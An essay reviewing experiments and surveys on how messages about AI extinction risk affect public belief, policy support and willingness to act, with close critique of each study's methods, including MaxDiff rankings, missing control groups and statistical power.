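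In a pilot study, Noah Wilson tested a three-minute explanation of superintelligence. It didn't mention killer robots, and used an example from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra about a child in charge of a business. After reading it, 52 percent of readers were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 percent were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These percentages don't account for any readers who became less concerned or less supportive. The study also had no comparison group that read something else, so it's hard to know how many people would have reported a change just because they were asked about AI.

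On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of MIRI, gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

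People answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and were told to assume that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the median answer rose from the range centred on 50 percent to the one centred on 70 percent.

The 20-point rise in the median makes the event sound more persuasive than it was. A median can only jump from one range to the next, so a few people crossing a boundary near the middle moved it that far. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down.

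| How much people said they already knew about the arguments | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had no prior knowledge. Newcomers changed their estimates most, which makes sense if the others had already heard the arguments and made up their minds. The expert row is based on only two people, both of whom lowered their estimates. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so people who were surprised by the talk might have rated their prior knowledge lower than they would have beforehand.

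The audience was not representative of the public. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Afterwards, 96 percent agreed, and the share who strongly agreed had risen from 73 to 85 percent. There was no control group, and some attendees may have felt they were expected to give a higher number. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If unconvinced people were more likely to skip the second, the true change was smaller.

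Still, few of these people were less worried after an hour-long session on the claim that everyone will die, in which a moderator raised objections. People who would never have bought the book might react differently.

### Eighteen messages in competition

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a message as stark as the book's title triggers people's psychological defences and that most of the public will dismiss it. They tested the appeal of extinction messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They recruited participants through online panels and weighted the sample by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 election.

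They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

Messages about jobs, which they saw as closely associated with the cost of living, ranked first of the six themes, and messages about children were also highly effective. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was last or second to last in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

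The test used MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling. A respondent sees four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picks the most and the least compelling. She does this 15 times with different sets of four, so on average she sees each message

15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3 times.

Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times across the whole sample. A simple way to score a message is to take the percentage of appearances in which people picked it as most compelling and subtract the percentage in which they picked it as least compelling. For example, a message picked as most compelling in 20% of its appearances and least compelling in 30% scores −10. A score of zero means that people picked the message as most and least compelling equally often.

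In MaxDiff, people choose between messages instead of rating each one from 1 to 10. This removes differences in how people use the rating scale, since some give high ratings to everything and others never go above a 6. It also makes people who like several messages say which they like best.

### How a message can come last and still persuade

Each set of four messages produces one best and one worst choice. If all messages appear equally often, the scores must average zero, so some will be negative unless every message ties. This is true however good or bad the 18 messages are overall.

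When people choose between messages, an extinction message can finish last whether it raises or lowers support. In a hypothetical example, 10 percent of people would sign a petition on AI without reading anything, 30 percent would sign after a message about jobs, and 16 percent would sign after one about extinction. The extinction message raises signing by more than half, but it finishes last if people choose according to how strongly each message moves them and the other themes fall between these two. If it instead made people suspicious, so that only 4 percent signed after reading it, it would still finish last, possibly with exactly the same score.

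MaxDiff can't show whether the extinction claim wins or loses support for an advocate, because every participant sees messages and none reports an opinion before and after. Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that existential risk is "not an effective theme" for engaging the public therefore goes further than their test can support. Their finding that it is less effective than jobs or children is much better supported.

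An advocate with room for one sentence in an advertisement may need only the ranking, since she has to choose between extinction and jobs. The ranking is less useful if she has ten minutes to discuss both, or if someone asks her directly whether AI could kill everyone.

The test also depends on people knowing what would make them act. A parent may choose the message about children because it seems wrong to choose anything else, then do nothing. Someone who finds extinction implausible when reading a one-line message might change her mind after a longer explanation, as many newcomers at Harvard did. The fieldwork took place nine months before the hack of Hugging Face, which gave advocates a real incident to point to.

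Trippenbach and colleagues think *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* help people picture a catastrophe but may also lead them to group AI takeover with superhero villains. Their messages varied by theme and rhetorical tactic but not by whether they referred to science fiction, so extinction's low rank is no evidence for or against that second effect.

### Why extinction might move people less

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the low rank. The first comes from terror management theory, according to which people reminded of death defend themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and avoiding the subject. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI improves faster and faster feels unrealistic. The third is that people remember and engage with things they can relate to their own lives, and no one has lived through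 an AI takeover.

These reasons are plausible, but the message test didn't examine them, and the researchers acknowledge that they lack direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI. Someone could test the explanation about death, for example, by warning one group that AI will kill everyone and another that it will permanently take control of governments but leave people alive. If fear of death is the obstacle, the second warning should do better.

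Their own results suggest that avoiding thoughts of one's own death is an incomplete explanation. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill enormous numbers of people, did better than messages about inequality and mental health. When focus groups discussed children, participants kept returning to two teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. Mentioning death doesn't seem to drive people away when they can imagine how it would happen, which better fits the explanation about personal experience.

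### A British trial of eleven arguments

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches social movements, ran a larger test, a randomised trial of 11 arguments about AI's harms with 3,467 people. It measured their willingness to act, and arguments about the environment ranked first while extinction ranked last. The Lab described the results in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*.

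*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, gives some of the scores. Arguments about the environment scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The scale seems to set the best argument at 100. If zero represents people who read no argument about AI, the extinction argument made people more willing to act, by about a seventh as much as the environmental argument did. Otherwise, a score of 14 could mean that the extinction argument had no effect or even a negative one.

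Extinction ranked last in both the American and the British test, which used different methods. The tests also compared extinction with different subjects, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. Jobs ranked first in the American test but did less well in the British one, where the environment was among the options.

The forum post stresses that more than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. This shows that many were willing to make a small effort. Showing that people who read about the environment signed more often than people who read about extinction would require the figure for each group.

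According to the Lab, anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. The trial assigned arguments at random but couldn't assign emotions, so people who were already inclined to act may have been angrier. If anger does prompt action, extinction messages have a disadvantage that rewording won't easily fix, because a future superintelligence gives people nobody in particular to be angry with, unless the advocate directs their anger at the companies trying to build it. A proposed data centre, by contrast, has an owner, a planning application and a council that can reject it.

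The post finds the same pattern outside experiments. In London in February 2026, about 300 people joined the largest protest yet by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition is much easier than travelling to a protest, and residents of the town had their own water and electricity bills at stake. A fairer comparison would offer the same people the same action for both causes.

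The post also reports, citing the Seismic Foundation, that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, despite an increase in messages about existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues also draw on the foundation's survey, but describe concern as steady at around 60 percent. Even a real fall wouldn't show that the messages had failed, because concern might have fallen further without them.

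The British results could shift with the news. Participants' written answers showed a surge of anger about child safety in the week when the press widely covered the sexualised images that people had made with the chatbot Grok. The trial ended before the Hugging Face hack, which might have prompted a similar reaction about loss of control.

### One victim or a statistic

Extinction messages usually describe billions of deaths without focusing on any one person. Tabi Ward led an experiment for an honours thesis to test whether this matters. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, each read a short story about a biased facial recognition system, a deepfake, a harmful chatbot or a chemical weapon that AI had helped to design. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem.

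Concern about AI risks rose after every story, and significantly more after stories about one person. Participants also rated those stories as more vivid, and in a statistical analysis, vividness accounted for the extra concern. As with the students who watched *Robot and Frank*, this kind of analysis can't prove each causal step. Sympathy for the victim, for example, could have both made the stories seem more vivid and raised concern.

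The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent. It was the only one set in a hypothetical future; the others resembled real news. People can therefore be moved by a disaster that hasn't happened if the story is about a particular victim. None of the stories was about extinction, but an advocate could describe one family's last week instead of the death of eight billion people. That would be more vivid, but also closer to a film plot, with the invented details that Yudkowsky warned about.

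Stories were less effective in Trippenbach and colleagues' study than in Ward's. Their least compelling message on mental health was a one-line story about an AI that was "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Ward's participants read a whole story and reported how concerned they were, whereas Trippenbach's chose between single lines based on how compelling they found them. A single sentence may be too short to make readers care about a character.

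FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is the largest recent American project on how to talk about AI. The institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm. The messages it tested were about what AI is and how it reproduces bias, so the results don't show whether advocates should avoid mentioning extinction. The survey experiments, which included 7,867 of the project's 8,255 participants, ended in March 2023, before the public debate about extinction had properly begun.

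A small pilot within the project is more relevant to films. Researchers asked 250 people what AI was, and some described a conscious being that acts by itself. Each person then read one of several one-sentence definitions. The two most effective definitions described AI as identifying patterns in large amounts of data, and people who read them focused less on consciousness. One of the two also said that AI isn't aware in the way humans are.

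An advocate could use such a definition to stop people from picturing a conscious robot, without mentioning the Terminator. But it might also make them less worried, because a process that identifies patterns doesn't sound deadly. FrameWorks Institute didn't ask about extinction, so we can't tell from its pilot which effect would be stronger.

### Belief, policy support and action

The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because a message can change one measure without changing the others. For example, a man who already wants the government to regulate AI might read about extinction and raise his estimate of its probability from 2 to 6 percent. He might still give the same answer about regulation and not sign a petition, because he can't see what his signature would change. His response would count as a success in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment but as a failure in Social Change Lab's.

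A large majority of Americans already want AI companies to meet independent safety standards, so policy support has little room to grow. In the first round of Engagious's focus groups, participants supported all six policies put to them, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. An advocate who wants only these policies may not need to convince anyone that extinction is likely.

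In that round, the script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. This is a problem for the strategy behind the 2023 statement, which depended on prominent signatories. In the second round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the Hugging Face story, which it said made catastrophic risks seem more plausible.

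To get around extinction's low rank, Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that campaigners could mobilise people over jobs and children, then press for rules that would also guard against catastrophe, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They admit that the plan could stall. Public anger about chatbots and teenagers might produce only an age limit. An advocate who thinks only a halt to development would prevent extinction has more reason to make the extinction claim openly, since few people would demand a halt to protect jobs or stop chatbots from harming teenagers.

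A study of climate messages found the same gap between feeling and action. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report on climate change or an AI-written letter from the future. Some letters were written as if by the parent's own child. The letters increased empathic concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policies or on donations to an environmental charity, and the personal letters had no more effect than the others.

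Social Change Lab found a similar drop-off when it tested five ways of defending the right to protest on about 3,500 British adults. Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026) report in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* that all five improved attitudes and three made people more willing to act. Only the message that gave examples of successful protests changed what people did, raising the share who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP by 2 percentage points. Warning that the right was under threat made people no more willing to act than an unrelated text did.

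Extinction warnings also mostly describe a threat. Adding evidence that public pressure can change how companies build AI might help them more than any decision about whether to mention films, though nobody seems to have tested this in an experiment. A test would need a large sample. If the AI trial divided its 3,467 participants equally among the 11 arguments, each group had about 315 people, and the trial could usually detect a difference in petition signing between two groups only if it was at least about 10 percentage points. It would almost certainly have missed an improvement of 2 points, like the one in the protest trial.
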